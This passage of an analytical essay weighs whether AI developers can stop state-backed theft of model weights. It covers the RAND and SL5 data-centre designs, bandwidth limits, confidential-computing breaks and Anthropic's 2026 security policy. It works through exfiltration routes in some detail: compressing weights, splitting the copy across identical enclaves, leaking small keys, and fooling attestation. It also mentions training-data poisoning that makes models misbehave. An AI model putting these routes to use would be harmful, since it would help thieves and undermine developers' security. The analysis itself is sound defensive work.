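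Sabotage tools can stay hidden even longer. *fast16* (2026), a report by the security company SentinelOne, describes a program from 2005 that corrupted the results of high-precision engineering calculations. Somebody had uploaded a copy to a public malware-scanning service nearly a decade before the report, and almost no scanner flagged it. The Hacker News (2026) reported the discovery in April, about 21 years after the program was built.

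A calculation with invented numbers shows how much these biases matter. Suppose there are 200 well-guarded targets that states would like to steal from, and each has a 0.5 percent chance of a theft each year. Over 20 years, or 4,000 target-years, we should expect about 20 thefts. A list of 20 famous breaches would be frightening, even though each target had about a 90 percent chance of getting through the whole period without a theft.

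If only one theft in ten becomes public, the same list of 20 implies 200 thefts and a yearly chance of 5 percent. If only one in 50 becomes public, it implies 1,000 thefts and a yearly chance of 25 percent. The list is equally compatible with all three disclosure rates, so a developer can't use it alone to determine which yearly chance is right.

Even the correct yearly figure would not settle the impossibility version, because most targets face no top-priority operation in most years. If the 4,000 target-years included 40 such operations, and these produced all 20 thefts in the first example, half of the operations succeeded. If there were 400, only one in 20 did. A low yearly chance of theft can therefore coexist with a high success rate for top-priority operations, so pessimists are right not to be reassured by it.

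The denominator we need is therefore the number of top-priority attempts, including failures, to copy something large from a system in use. We would have to group the attempts by quality of defence and record how long each one lasted. The count should also include operations that planners abandoned because the target looked too hard, since these are successes for the defence. Only the attacking states hold most of this information. Defenders can't count attempts they never noticed, and neither side has much reason to publish what it knows. Without those records, a longer list of breaches will add very little to what we know about the success rate.

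### Root keys and nuclear weapons

Brundage answers the list of breaches with two examples of things he thinks defenders have protected well. The first is the root keys behind secure websites. When a browser connects to a bank's website, it checks a certificate that a certificate authority has vouched for, and the chain of vouching leads back to a secret number called a root key. Anyone who copied that number could impersonate a huge number of websites. Brundage writes that such keys would be worth billions of dollars to a thief and that their owners routinely keep them safe. The second example is nuclear weapons, which nobody has stolen and used against an American city.

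| | Root key | Nuclear weapon | Weights in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a thief must take | A few kilobytes at most | A heavy, guarded object | Terabytes |
| Normal use | Signs a few lesser certificates, often offline | Stands ready | Answers customers around the clock |
| What leaves in normal use | Signatures designed not to reveal the key | Nothing | Answers that carry a little information about the weights |
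| After a theft | The original is still there | The weapon is missing | The original is still there |

Like weights, root keys can benefit people who never read them. A browser needs only a signature made with the key, and a customer needs only the model's answer. Brundage argues from this similarity that good hardware could hold weights in something like a deep vault while letting approved traffic in and out. Weights also have the advantage of being large, since a root key is small enough to leak through almost any gap.

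In other respects root keys are easier to protect than model weights. Although the system they support serves billions of people, a root key's owner can keep it offline and locked away, and use lesser keys for routine signing. A model's weights have to be in use whenever the model answers a query. Cryptographers also designed signatures so that even a huge number of them should not reveal the key, and nobody has a comparable guarantee for a language model's answers.

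Brundage expects the objection that nuclear weapons are easy to guard because nobody uses them all the time. He replies that they must be available the moment a government needs them, and that governments have spent billions of dollars and hundreds of thousands of person-years on keeping them both ready and secure. This shows that strict security can coexist with availability, though a warhead that stands ready for decades differs from a model that thousands of people are using at any moment.

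The bigger problem with the nuclear comparison is that the most capable attackers may have had little reason to steal a bomb. As Brundage says himself, building one is cheaper than stealing one, or at least carries less risk of being killed. The states capable of a top-priority operation mostly have their own weapons or could make them, so the good record may reflect a lack of serious attempts. Weights are more like a bomb's design, because a spy can copy either and leave the original in place. The record for designs is worse, since Soviet spies got the design of the American plutonium bomb out of the Manhattan Project, one of the most closely guarded programmes of the Second World War.

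The absence of known warhead thefts is good evidence that custody has worked, because a missing warhead should show up in the next inventory. The absence of known root key thefts is weaker evidence, because a state that had copied a key could use it rarely, against a few carefully chosen people, and its owner might never find out. Root keys are the better analogy for weights, but they have the same lack of evidence about undetected theft.

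## Data centres designed in 2026 to withstand a top-priority state operation

We can't tell from past breaches whether a defence built from the start around one very large file would hold, but engineers can design one and let others look for its weak points. Two groups published such designs in 2026. RAND described data centres that would run finished models for a limited set of users. The SL5 Task Force, the non-profit project behind the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, drafted rules for a developer's whole research network. If either design would stop a top-priority operation, the impossibility version of the claim is false, at least for the kind of use the design allows.

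### RAND's site for running finished models

RAND's design, published in August 2026, covers only inference. A developer trains the model elsewhere and brings the finished weights to the site, which uses them to answer questions. Protecting such a site is much easier than protecting a research laboratory, because the software can stay fixed and nobody inside needs to change the model.

The design starts with partitioning the site into separate machines that each do one job and share only a few narrow channels. For example, one machine might receive prompts, a second might hold the weights and compute answers, and a third might check the answers before they leave. An intruder who takes over the first machine can then send prompts, as any user can. To reach the weights, the intruder must break into the second machine through a channel that accepts only one kind of message. RAND also wants purpose-built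 hardware with as few features as possible, since an ordinary server contains a lot of code that an inference site does not need and an attacker might exploit.

One-way links called data diodes join the partitions. A typical diode has a light source at one end of a fibre and a light sensor at the other, with nothing at the sensor end that could send light back. Route Fifty's *Security compliance and collaboration* (2020) compares it to the exit from an airport's departure area, which travellers can't use to get back in. An ordinary network cable carries signals both ways even when files move in only one direction, because the receiving computer sends acknowledgements. An intruder can hide data in the timing of those acknowledgements.

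A site that answers questions needs at least two diodes, one for prompts coming in and one for answers going out. Nothing can leak out through the incoming diode, but stolen weights could leave through the outgoing one because the hardware transmits them like any other data. The outgoing diode still helps because everything must leave by one known exit, where a small device can check the format of each message and count the bytes. The technology is well established. An Australian government rule, which myctrl.tools reproduces as *ISM-0645*, requires a high-assurance evaluation of any diode that controls the flow of data between secret and public networks.

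RAND's third technique is formal verification, which proves that a component behaves correctly. Engineers write down a property in mathematical notation, such as "no sequence of inputs makes more than 10,000 bytes leave in any second", and describe the circuit or program in the same notation. They then construct a proof that anything matching the description must have the property, and a computer checks each step. The proof covers every possible input, whereas testing covers only a sample. A component that reads a 64-bit number has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion a second would take nearly 600 years.

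RAND would apply formal verification to the most critical components and to the protocols that carry messages between partitions. The method works best on small components, which is another reason to strip out features. Galois' *High Voltage* describes a trial, funded by RAND's AI security centre, that set out to verify about 1,200 lines of code that Linux computers use to open an encrypted connection. The trial used AI to write proofs much faster than people can, so engineers will probably be able to verify larger components soon. But a proof covers only the properties someone wrote down, and only the design as described. It doesn't rule out a chip that a factory has altered, or a leak through power use if the description omits power use.

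RAND recommends these sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A defence ministry whose analysts want to consult a model could probably accept fixed software and few outside connections, but a company that updates its chatbot every few weeks for hundreds of millions of customers could not.

RAND writes that developers can build the sites today, but it also recommends that they begin detailed design and prototyping. The diodes exist, and engineers know how to verify small components, but nobody has yet combined them in a working AI data centre. RAND's position is still a notable change from 2024, when it judged that SL5 was not yet possible. It changed its assessment mostly by no longer requiring the sites to support general use.

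### The SL5 Standard and its enclaves

Thiergart and colleagues took on the harder problem of protecting a model while its developer trains it, studies it and uses it for research. Their draft standard, from March 2026, builds on the US government's general catalogue of security controls but covers only those that take years to prepare, such as those for buildings and chips.

The standard sets two boundaries, one inside the other. The outer one surrounds the SL5 Network, which can span several sites but has no connection to any outside network. The inner one surrounds each Weight Enclave, an isolated group of machines that holds the weights and does all the work that needs direct access to them. Each enclave must fit in a single facility.

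Only code that has passed testing and carries a valid signature can run in an enclave, and nobody can open an interactive coding session there. Researchers or the model can still run quick experiments on confined machines in the outer network. Those machines can query the model but can't read its weights.

Even if current chips run only signed code, an intruder who controls the host computer might be able to leak the weights by chaining together approved operations that are each harmless alone. Thiergart and colleagues suggest two remedies. The chip's built-in software could accept operations only in an approved order, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design. Or engineers could merge many small operations into a few large ones and verify that these don't leak the weights, either singly or in combination.

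The physical rules come largely from the US government's specifications for rooms that hold its most sensitive intelligence. Staff enter through pairs of interlocking doors that stop anyone from following them in, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including repair technicians, needs a constant escort. The rules forbid wireless devices. Electronics give off faint radio signals that can reveal the data inside, so the racks that process the weights need shielding that weakens those signals by 100 decibels, a factor of 10 billion in power.

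Hardware at the edge of each enclave limits how many bytes can leave per second, whatever the software inside does. This may be both the simplest control and the most important one for preventing theft of the weights. Thiergart and colleagues treat it as the backstop that should hold even if an intruder has got past every other control undetected.

### How long a terabyte takes to leave

Before the standard existed, the forum post *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* proposed capping the data that leaves a developer's inference servers, so that even an attacker with complete control of the servers couldn't get the weights out. Weights are large enough for this to work, but a stolen password is so small that it would fit under any cap that allowed a day's email through.

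If outbound data is limited to r bytes per second, copying out a model of S bytes takes at least S/r seconds. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a trillion bytes (1 terabyte). At 1 megabyte per second, copying it out takes a million seconds, or about 12 days. At 10 kilobytes per second, it takes 100 million seconds, or a little over three years, and the model will be badly out of date by then.

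The defender wants the lowest possible limit on outgoing data, but it must be high enough for users to receive their answers. A token of English text takes up about four bytes, so 10 kilobytes per second carries about 2,500 tokens per second. That can supply about 450 people reading continuously at 250 words a minute, which would suit a ministry or an internal research team. A public service that sends out a million tokens per second needs about 4 megabytes per second, enough to transfer a terabyte in about three days. If the operator compressed the text to a quarter of its size, the limit could fall to 1 megabyte per second, but a thief could still take a full copy of the weights in 12 days.

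A public service could try to get around this by splitting its traffic among 400 enclaves, each with its own copy of the model and its own 10-kilobyte limit. A thief who broke into one enclave would still need three years to copy the file. But the enclaves would probably run identical software, so a flaw that let the thief into one might let them into all. The thief could then copy a different 1/400 of the file from each enclave and finish in three days. A data limit therefore protects a small internal deployment far better than a mass public one.

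Compression helps the thief more than the defender. Nevo described storing each weight in four bits instead of eight and taking only one sub-model in eight. Together, these two reductions would shrink the terabyte model to 62.5 gigabytes.

But a thief who used the whole link would block the model's answers to users, who would notice immediately. The last column of this table therefore assumes that the thief takes only 5 percent of the link.

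| Limit on outgoing data | Ordinary answers it can carry | Time to copy all 1 TB | Time to copy 62.5 GB | Time to copy 62.5 GB on 5 percent of the link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kB/s | 2,500 tokens per second | 3.2 years | 72 days | 4 years |
| 1 MB/s | 250,000 tokens per second | 12 days | 17 hours | 14 days |
| 4 MB/s | 1 million tokens per second | 3 days | 4 hours | 4 days |

Whether 72 days is long enough to detect a theft depends on how well the defender monitors for intruders. Suppose the defender has a 10 percent chance each month of discovering a theft in progress. A thief who needs 38 months to copy the whole terabyte has about a 2 percent chance of finishing unnoticed, compared with about 78 percent for one who needs 72 days. A slow link is therefore a strong defence only with competent monitoring, or when the limit is low enough that even compressed weights would take too long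 to copy.

The defender can also reduce how much output needs to leave the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its responses before they leave, or sending out only a high-level plan for an experiment and having a weaker model outside carry it out. If only a tenth of the tokens have to leave, the same limit supports ten times as much work. Their draft doesn't yet give the actual number, and they warn that the method fails if a model isn't much larger than the output its users need.

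A commenter on *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* defended the idea on different grounds, arguing that a bandwidth limit is easier to reason about than most security measures. A defender who relies on a slow cable has to trust the cable and be sure that there is no other way out, but does not have to trust that millions of lines of code are flawless.

### People, drives and suppliers

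An employee could also carry the weights out of the building. A memory card the size of a fingernail can hold a terabyte, so someone who managed to copy the weights onto one could take out in a minute what would take three years to send through the cable. The two-person rule, the escorts and the ban on unsigned code all make the weights hard to copy. A state would need to recruit two people on the same shift, or recruit one and exploit a flaw in the software. That is much harder than Schulte's theft from the CIA, but it is within the means of a top-priority operation.

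The standard also gives staff a legitimate reason to take drives out of an enclave. Enclaves may not connect to each other directly by network, so staff have to carry any large transfer between them on encrypted drives. A thief who steals such a drive can't read it without the key, but a typical key is only 32 bytes long and could be sent out within the data limit in a few thousandths of a second. The drive's protection therefore depends entirely on keeping the key secret. Thiergart and colleagues want keys to stay in dedicated hardware that the host computer can't read, and suggest dividing secrets so that no one person can authorise an operation on the weights.

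Private employers have weaker tools than governments for judging whom to trust. Under the standard, employers would have staff fill in a private version of the form that US officials complete for a security clearance, and would rescreen the most trusted people every 13 months. But a company can check only the records it is legally allowed to see, and the draft does not settle how far employers can monitor staff under the privacy laws of California and Illinois. California's laws matter most here because OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco.

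The draft would also let a company's own security chief certify its facilities. Thiergart and colleagues list whether this provides any real assurance as an unresolved question. The CIA's breached network had also passed that kind of self-certification. The obvious remedy is an outside inspector with the power to refuse approval. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) go further in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, proposing to make the security of frontier developers a national responsibility instead of a business decision.

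A state could also tamper with equipment before it arrives. Thiergart and colleagues propose that developers test a sample of AI chips on delivery, X-ray critical hardware and keep lists of approved manufacturers. Sampling works against widespread tampering but works poorly against an attacker who alters only a few chips. If a state had altered 100 chips in a delivery of 10,000, a developer who examined 100 at random would miss all the altered chips about 36 percent of the time. With only ten altered chips, that figure rises to about 90 percent.

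A tampered chip inside an enclave still has to get the weights out. It faces the same slow link as any other intruder, and the shielding should block a hidden radio. The attack on Natanz only had to get in. Tampering with the device that enforces the link's speed limit would be more dangerous, but that device can be small enough to verify formally and inspect one by one. A developer could also put two of them in series from different makers, as the standard already requires for the devices that encrypt traffic between sites. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy institute IAPS, recommends that the US Commerce Department map the supply chains of AI data centres and discourage the use of Chinese components. That would help with China's easiest route to tampering, but it wouldn't remove the problem.

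### The state of confidential computing

Confidential computing is meant to protect the weights even from someone who controls the machine. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that, on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, it encrypts the links between the main processor and the AI chips, and between one AI chip and another. The AI chip releases its keys only after a check called attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement of what software it has loaded, so that a remote user can verify the machine before trusting it.

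*CloakLM* (2026) argues that confidential computing mainly protects data on the move, and that an attacker who manages to read the AI chip's own memory can reconstruct the model, partly because standard software stores the weights in large, orderly blocks. The Blackwell study, by contrast, counts weights in that memory as protected. Both can be right if the system keeps other software out of the memory but leaves the contents usable to someone who gets in anyway. *CloakLM* proposes scattering and shuffling the weights so that a raw copy would be jumbled.

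Researchers have also repeatedly broken the processor protections that Nvidia's system relies on. SecurityWeek reported that a team from Purdue University and Georgia Tech placed a device between a server's processor and its memory and recovered secret keys from Intel and AMD systems. With some of those keys, an attacker could pass Nvidia's attestation check while running AI work without protection. Neither Intel nor AMD planned a fix, according to SC Media. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes another attack that combines control of the server with a device attached to its memory.

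Some attacks do not need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) extracted a root secret from an older generation of AMD processors using software alone. Attestation may also have a flaw. Research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden, summarised in SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), found that a user can check a genuine server and still send data to a compromised one. The team tried seven ways of tying the check to the connection, and none prevented this. A developer sending its weights to a distant data centre could therefore, in principle, verify one machine and deliver the weights to another.

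These results would seriously undermine a plan to keep weights in rented data centres and rely on confidential computing to protect them. Strangers can get close to such machines without breaking in. Feldman (2026) points out in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* that a Chinese company can rent the server next door.

Physical attacks on confidential computing are less of a threat to the 2026 designs, which put the machines in guarded buildings with no outside tenants. An attacker must get past the guards before attaching anything to a server. But if anyone who reaches the hardware can defeat confidential computing, then physical security and confidential computing are really one layer against that person, and a site that claims eight layers of security may have seven.

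The better solution is still a tamper-resistant module that runs the model and never releases its weights, which RAND found missing in 2024. In July 2026 the research agenda *AI Security Priorities* listed it as not yet developed, and observed that existing protections had not been built to withstand sustained attack by highly capable adversaries. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether chips that meet their requirements will be available in time. Chip makers have to include the security features before they finalise a design, so a developer can't add them after delivery. Developers also run their models on chips from several makers, and a model is only as safe as the weakest chip or site that runs it, as elsiejang1 notes in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*.

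### Training and research need wider access

An inference site can do without most of the access that makes weights hard to protect, but training requires it. During training, the weights change constantly, thousands of chips exchange data, and engineers step in when something goes wrong. Afterwards, researchers want to fine-tune the model, test it and study its internals. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, the SL5 project's leader said that some developers' weights were still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, although she expected this to become less common.

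A thief needs only one copy, so a model's safety depends on its least protected stage. Suppose a state has a 5 percent chance of stealing the weights from an inference site built to RAND's design and a 50 percent chance of stealing them during training. The chance of at least one theft is then about 52 percent, and making the inference site perfectly secure would lower it only to 50 percent. RAND's design therefore does little to prevent theft from a developer that trains on an ordinary network.

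*CloakLM* treats training as safer than inference, because training happens on tightly controlled infrastructure while inference often takes place in shared data centres. This fairly describes today's commercial practice, but inference would become the safer stage if developers built RAND's sites for inference and left training as it is.

The SL5 Standard moves training and the study of model internals into the enclaves to try to close this gap. This slows work, because an engineer who wants to try a small change to the training code must get it tested and signed before it can run next to the weights. Enclaves also can't contain the know-how that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied, and a state that gets it may have less need to steal the weights.

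Training across several sites is even harder. The chips in a large training run normally share updates every few seconds, which the enclave's data limit rules out between buildings. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether even several encryption devices in series could secure a long-distance link against a leading state. If they can't, developers would have to carry updates between sites on drives. The draft gives a speculative example of distributed training in which couriers synchronise the sites once a day. This would seriously handicap a developer whose largest training runs need more power than one site can supply, and it may be the most expensive requirement in the standard.

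Incoming data is a separate problem, because training needs huge amounts of outside text and code, and an attacker can plant material in it that later makes the model misbehave. The standard requires all such data to be screened in a staging area, but Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available screening is inadequate against sophisticated attackers. Poisoned data can't carry the weights out by itself, but it could corrupt a model that writes or reviews the enclave's own security code, and developers increasingly use models for such work.

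### No finished site and no serious attack

The largest gap in the evidence is that no one has built a site to either design and tested it against an attacker as capable as a state. Every estimate above of how long a theft would take depends on the limit working as described and on no forgotten maintenance cable bypassing it. Real sites have contractors, rushed repairs and equipment that doesn't match the drawings.

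Official rules are also at an early stage, so an inspector visiting a finished site would have little settled guidance to check it against. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's review of threats and gaps, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), was still a first public draft in July. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the American think tank FAI, treats sites for training frontier models as a distinct class of infrastructure because of the value they concentrate, and finds that common security standards were not written with them in mind.

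To be 95 percent confident that a top-priority operation has less than a one-in-four chance of success, a defender would need to survive 11 independent attempts without a loss. No government will spend several years' worth of top-priority operations on a rehearsal, so evidence will have to come from smaller tests in which skilled attackers are given some of the access they would otherwise have to gain. For example, a team could receive full control of the enclave's software and try to get a dummy file the same size as the weights past the data limit. Confidence would grow gradually if several strong teams failed at that and others failed to bribe or sneak their way in. The SL5 Standard builds on a catalogue of controls that already calls for regular exfiltration tests.

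For now, the two designs are moderate evidence against the impossibility version for a model that a few hundred people use inside a guarded site. Anyone who still holds that version has to explain how a state would get a terabyte out through a slow link, past pairs of vetted staff, before anyone noticed. Bribery and tampered hardware are possible answers, but they only give reason to think that a theft might succeed, which is far from showing that it nearly always would. The designs are much weaker evidence about a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, because neither could serve that many people.

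### Whether the defence will arrive too late

A critic could still object that the defence won't be ready in time. The SL5 Task Force is aiming for 2028 or 2029, and its main intended user is a developer close to automating AI research. Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028, and a January 2026 essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI might be only one or two years from building its own successors. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the task force says that on the default path, SL5 will probably come after AI can automate AI research.

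The project wants developers to be able to switch on SL5 within about six months of deciding to, which is possible only if they have already done the slow parts, putting up the buildings and ordering suitable chips. A company that waits until its model is obviously worth stealing will be able to write new software quickly but not redesign a chip. RAND's inference sites might be ready sooner, since they use existing technology, but they would protect only models that have finished training.

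The objection is strong, and it bears on the shortfall version. If a developer trains a model in 2027 that a state badly wants, a defence due in 2029 won't protect that model in the meantime. The objection doesn't support the impossibility version, because a defence can still work even if it arrives late.

SL5 would still be useful if it arrived late. Suppose a developer faces a 20 percent chance of theft each year until SL5 is in place and a 2 percent chance each year afterwards. Over five years, the chance of losing the weights is about 67 percent if SL5 never arrives, 40 percent if it arrives after two years and 10 percent if it is there from the start. These invented figures understate the benefit, since later models will probably be more capable than the one at risk in the first two years.

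Developers can also shorten the dangerous period without waiting for new chips. They could keep their most capable models in small internal deployments, where a slow connection is tolerable, and give the public a weaker model. They could also limit outgoing data now, using ordinary hardware. These measures would fall short of SL5, and a company that held back its best model would lose sales to rivals that released theirs.

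## Anthropic's 2026 decision not to promise the highest security on its own

A secure design protects model weights only if a company builds it, and a company that does has rivals only a few months behind. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, stopped promising to reach whatever level of security its future models would need. It argued that some of the protections might be impossible unless other developers and governments acted too. Anthropic's account supports something close to the cost version of the claim. The company knows its own costs, but it would also save a lot of time and money if everyone believed its account.

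### From promises to recommendations

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models. The first version, from September 2023, consisted of if-then promises. If a model became capable enough to help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would have to add stricter safeguards, including some against the theft of the model's weights. If the safeguards weren't ready in time, Anthropic would pause. Anthropic called each package of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL), and described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined.

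Anthropic therefore never promised SL5 by name. It promised to find adequate security for each new model or stop. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, points out that even this promise had an exception. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its rules in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival heading for catastrophe. The second version broadened the exception, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protections.

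Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* took effect on 24 February 2026 and split the safeguards into two lists. The first covers what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals, and the second covers what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risks low. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the second list unilaterally because of a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused to install strong protections while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

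Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the change. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. Governments had moved slowly. The requirements at the higher levels were also very hard for a company to meet alone. As an example, Anthropic cited RAND's conclusion that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community.

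RAND's verdict doesn't fit the argument about rivals well. RAND mostly meant that the hardware didn't exist in 2024. If nobody can buy a tamper-resistant module for weights, a rival's promise to buy one too doesn't help much, though several large customers might persuade a chip maker to build it. The remark about the national security community is more relevant because it concerns help that no company can buy.

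### What the policy asks for now

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, keeps the two lists and the original wording on SL4. For the thresholds at which theft matters most, they look like this:

| What a model can do | What Anthropic will do alone | What it recommends to every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft of weights |
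| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Apply protections at least as strong to more uses of the model | Security roughly in line with SL4, depending on the likely attackers |
| Fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams | Complete ambitious security research projects, and log and analyse all critical development work | Security roughly in line with SL4, and a strong argument that covers attackers backed by top-tier states |

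SL4 appears only in the recommendations, and SL5 doesn't appear at all. In the last row, Anthropic asks developers to show that stealing weights would not make even a team backed by a top-tier state much more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic estimates that this would take about SL4, so even its ambitious recommendations call for a level of security that RAND would expect a top-priority operation to beat.

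That gap might narrow because Anthropic would set the level of security by the strongest plausible attacker that is not bound by a credible safety regime. If a future agreement bound the leading states, developers could treat them as less of a threat. But the agreement would make little difference here unless other countries could check that the spying had stopped, which is difficult because copying weights leaves the original in place.

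Anthropic sets out its more concrete plans in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of non-binding goals on which it grades itself. As of October 2026, the main security goal is to complete a strong majority of a long list of improvements by 1 July 2027. In the same document, Anthropic says its systems could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. It expects to have met most of its goals by then, but if such systems arrive before the security improvements are finished, its most valuable weights yet could be incompletely protected for several months.

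### Critics who saw a retreat

Many readers took the February change as a broken promise. Williams and Freund report that some people lost trust in Anthropic because it had let them believe its pledge to pause was binding. Williams and Freund's first reaction was "rather negative", mainly because dropping the pledge makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks. They also feared that other companies, many of which had modelled their policies on Anthropic's, would use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs.

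Their most useful observation is that the new policy changes the default. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from a high level of protection and could lower it if rivals didn't keep up. Now it starts from a lower level and will raise it only if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. The two rules could lead to much the same protections if Anthropic had perfect information about its rivals, but it concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. In those cases, the new rule leaves out the stronger protections that the old one would have kept.

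Williams and Freund nonetheless came to view the change more favorably. They thought Anthropic had three options: keep the pledge and fall behind, keep it but use the exit, or drop it and explain why. They preferred honesty about the constraints to a promise that Anthropic would probably not keep. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they note that it did not lower any protection already in place. They still thought it could have promised more on its own with little downside, such as a minimum number of staff for its security goals. They also argued that if the problem really is collective action, Anthropic should be pushing much harder for regulation.

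I'd put the point about default levels above the point about trust, since a policy can disappoint people and still lead to good security.

### Four claims inside the cost version

A company that says it can't afford to stop a leading state from stealing its weights could mean any of four things, each with a different remedy.

| Claim | What it means | What would fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Money | A working defence costs more than the firm can raise | A subsidy or cheaper technology |
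| Speed | The defence slows research more than the firm can bear | Tools that protect the weights with less disruption |
| Rivals | The firm could bear the loss if its competitors bore it too | A rule that binds all of them |
| State inputs | Some of what the firm needs can come only from a government | A government willing to supply it |

Anthropic's experience shows that a private firm can afford some security. It activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, and in February 2026 it wrote that it had done so alone and "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". But also in May 2025, Anthropic changed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders and insiders whom a state has compromised. Much of the danger from a leading state comes from insiders it has compromised, so the reasonable cost of ASL-3 is weak evidence about the cost of SL5.

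### Money

The claim about money is the weakest of the four, at least for the largest developers. Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 report, estimated in a 2025 proposal for the American think tank IFP that full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. That would once have been more than an AI company could afford, but Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

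Anthropic has other uses for that money, and Nevo's figure is a rough estimate for a national programme, not for one firm. A smaller developer might well be unable to pay. Still, Brundage thinks direct costs such as staff and equipment matter much less than the time a company loses.

### Research speed

Security slows research. Restricting access to the weights limits what some employees can contribute. If a company divides up what its staff know about its models, fewer people look at each research problem. Researchers who find the rules annoying can leave for a competitor. Brundage writes that a company would find a 50 percent slowdown "simply untenable". He thinks most individual measures would slow research far less than that, but that adopting all of them at once would be very disruptive. He even suggests that the slowdown from some extreme measures could be infinite, because they might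 destroy the research advantage they were supposed to protect.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) provides the best public evidence of what a company can tolerate. In early April 2026 the company made hardening its defences a single company-wide goal that could override other work, including research. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, rotated some researchers out of model training and paused most new product features. It also cut the number of accounts with standing access to weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Teams returned to normal work once they had met strict criteria, which most did by early summer.

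Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models on 9 November, so a few months of disruption didn't stop it from competing. That is decent evidence against the claim that any serious security effort would ruin a private firm. It is much weaker evidence about SL5, because reassigning 150 engineers disrupts work for a season, while SL5 would make every researcher wait for signed code for as long as the enclaves were in use.

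The roadmap shows Anthropic trying to find out how large that permanent cost would be. In May it was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. It also postponed its research on them from May to September because it wanted the same people to work on ordinary hardening. By October it had built prototypes of its main workflows under extreme security, mostly to test how much they would reduce productivity. It had not focused on physical protections to match, but it planned to move inference systems into isolated environments in the near future. Anthropic gives no figure for the lost productivity, which matters more than any other number in judging whether the cost version is true.

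### How quickly a lead disappears

The number matters because it affects how long a firm's lead lasts. Suppose a firm is L months ahead of its nearest rival, and security slows the firm's research by a fraction s. Each month, the rival does a month's work and the firm does 1 − s months' work, so the lead shrinks by s months and is gone after L/s months.

If a firm with a three-month lead slows down by 10 percent, its lead lasts 30 months. If it slows down by 50 percent, the lead lasts six months. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei as saying that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The table applies the formula to leads of those sizes.

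| Lead at the start | Gone after, with a 10% slowdown | With a 25% slowdown | With a 50% slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months (American rival) | 30 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| 6 months (Chinese rival, low estimate) | 60 months | 24 months | 12 months |
| 12 months (Chinese rival, high estimate) | 120 months | 48 months | 24 months |

If a rule slows two rivals equally, neither gains on the other, though both reach each new capability later than they otherwise would. An American rule would not bind Chinese developers, so the lower rows still apply, but they allow much more slowing before the lead is gone. A six-month lead would last at least five years under a 10 percent slowdown and one year under a 50 percent slowdown.

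The formula assumes research at a steady pace. But if a firm's models do much of its research, a slower firm also has a weaker research workforce, so the lead would shrink faster than the table suggests.

A company can also survive losing its lead. After 60 months of a 10 percent slowdown, the firm in the first row would be three months behind its rival. It might lose some customers, but that would hardly put it out of business. A 50 percent slowdown would be much worse, leaving it three months behind after one year and nine months behind after two. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) hopes that Anthropic's good practices will spread because job candidates and customers reward them, and he concedes that this works to some extent even for a company that isn't in front. Mowshowitz (2026) emphasizes that concession in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He considers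 Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" and doubts that its example justifies racing to stay ahead. If he is right that second place is good enough, Anthropic can bear a larger burden than its policy implies.

### Rivals

The argument about rivals holds only if they would not follow a company that tightened its security alone, and their published plans gave Anthropic some reason to think they wouldn't. In his 2025 proposal for IFP, Nevo found that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. SL2 would not stop a criminal syndicate or an insider. He also found that OpenAI had committed to no concrete security measures for models that made chemical or biological terrorism significantly more likely. Anthropic went further than both by promising to maintain ASL-3 protections at a similar threshold.

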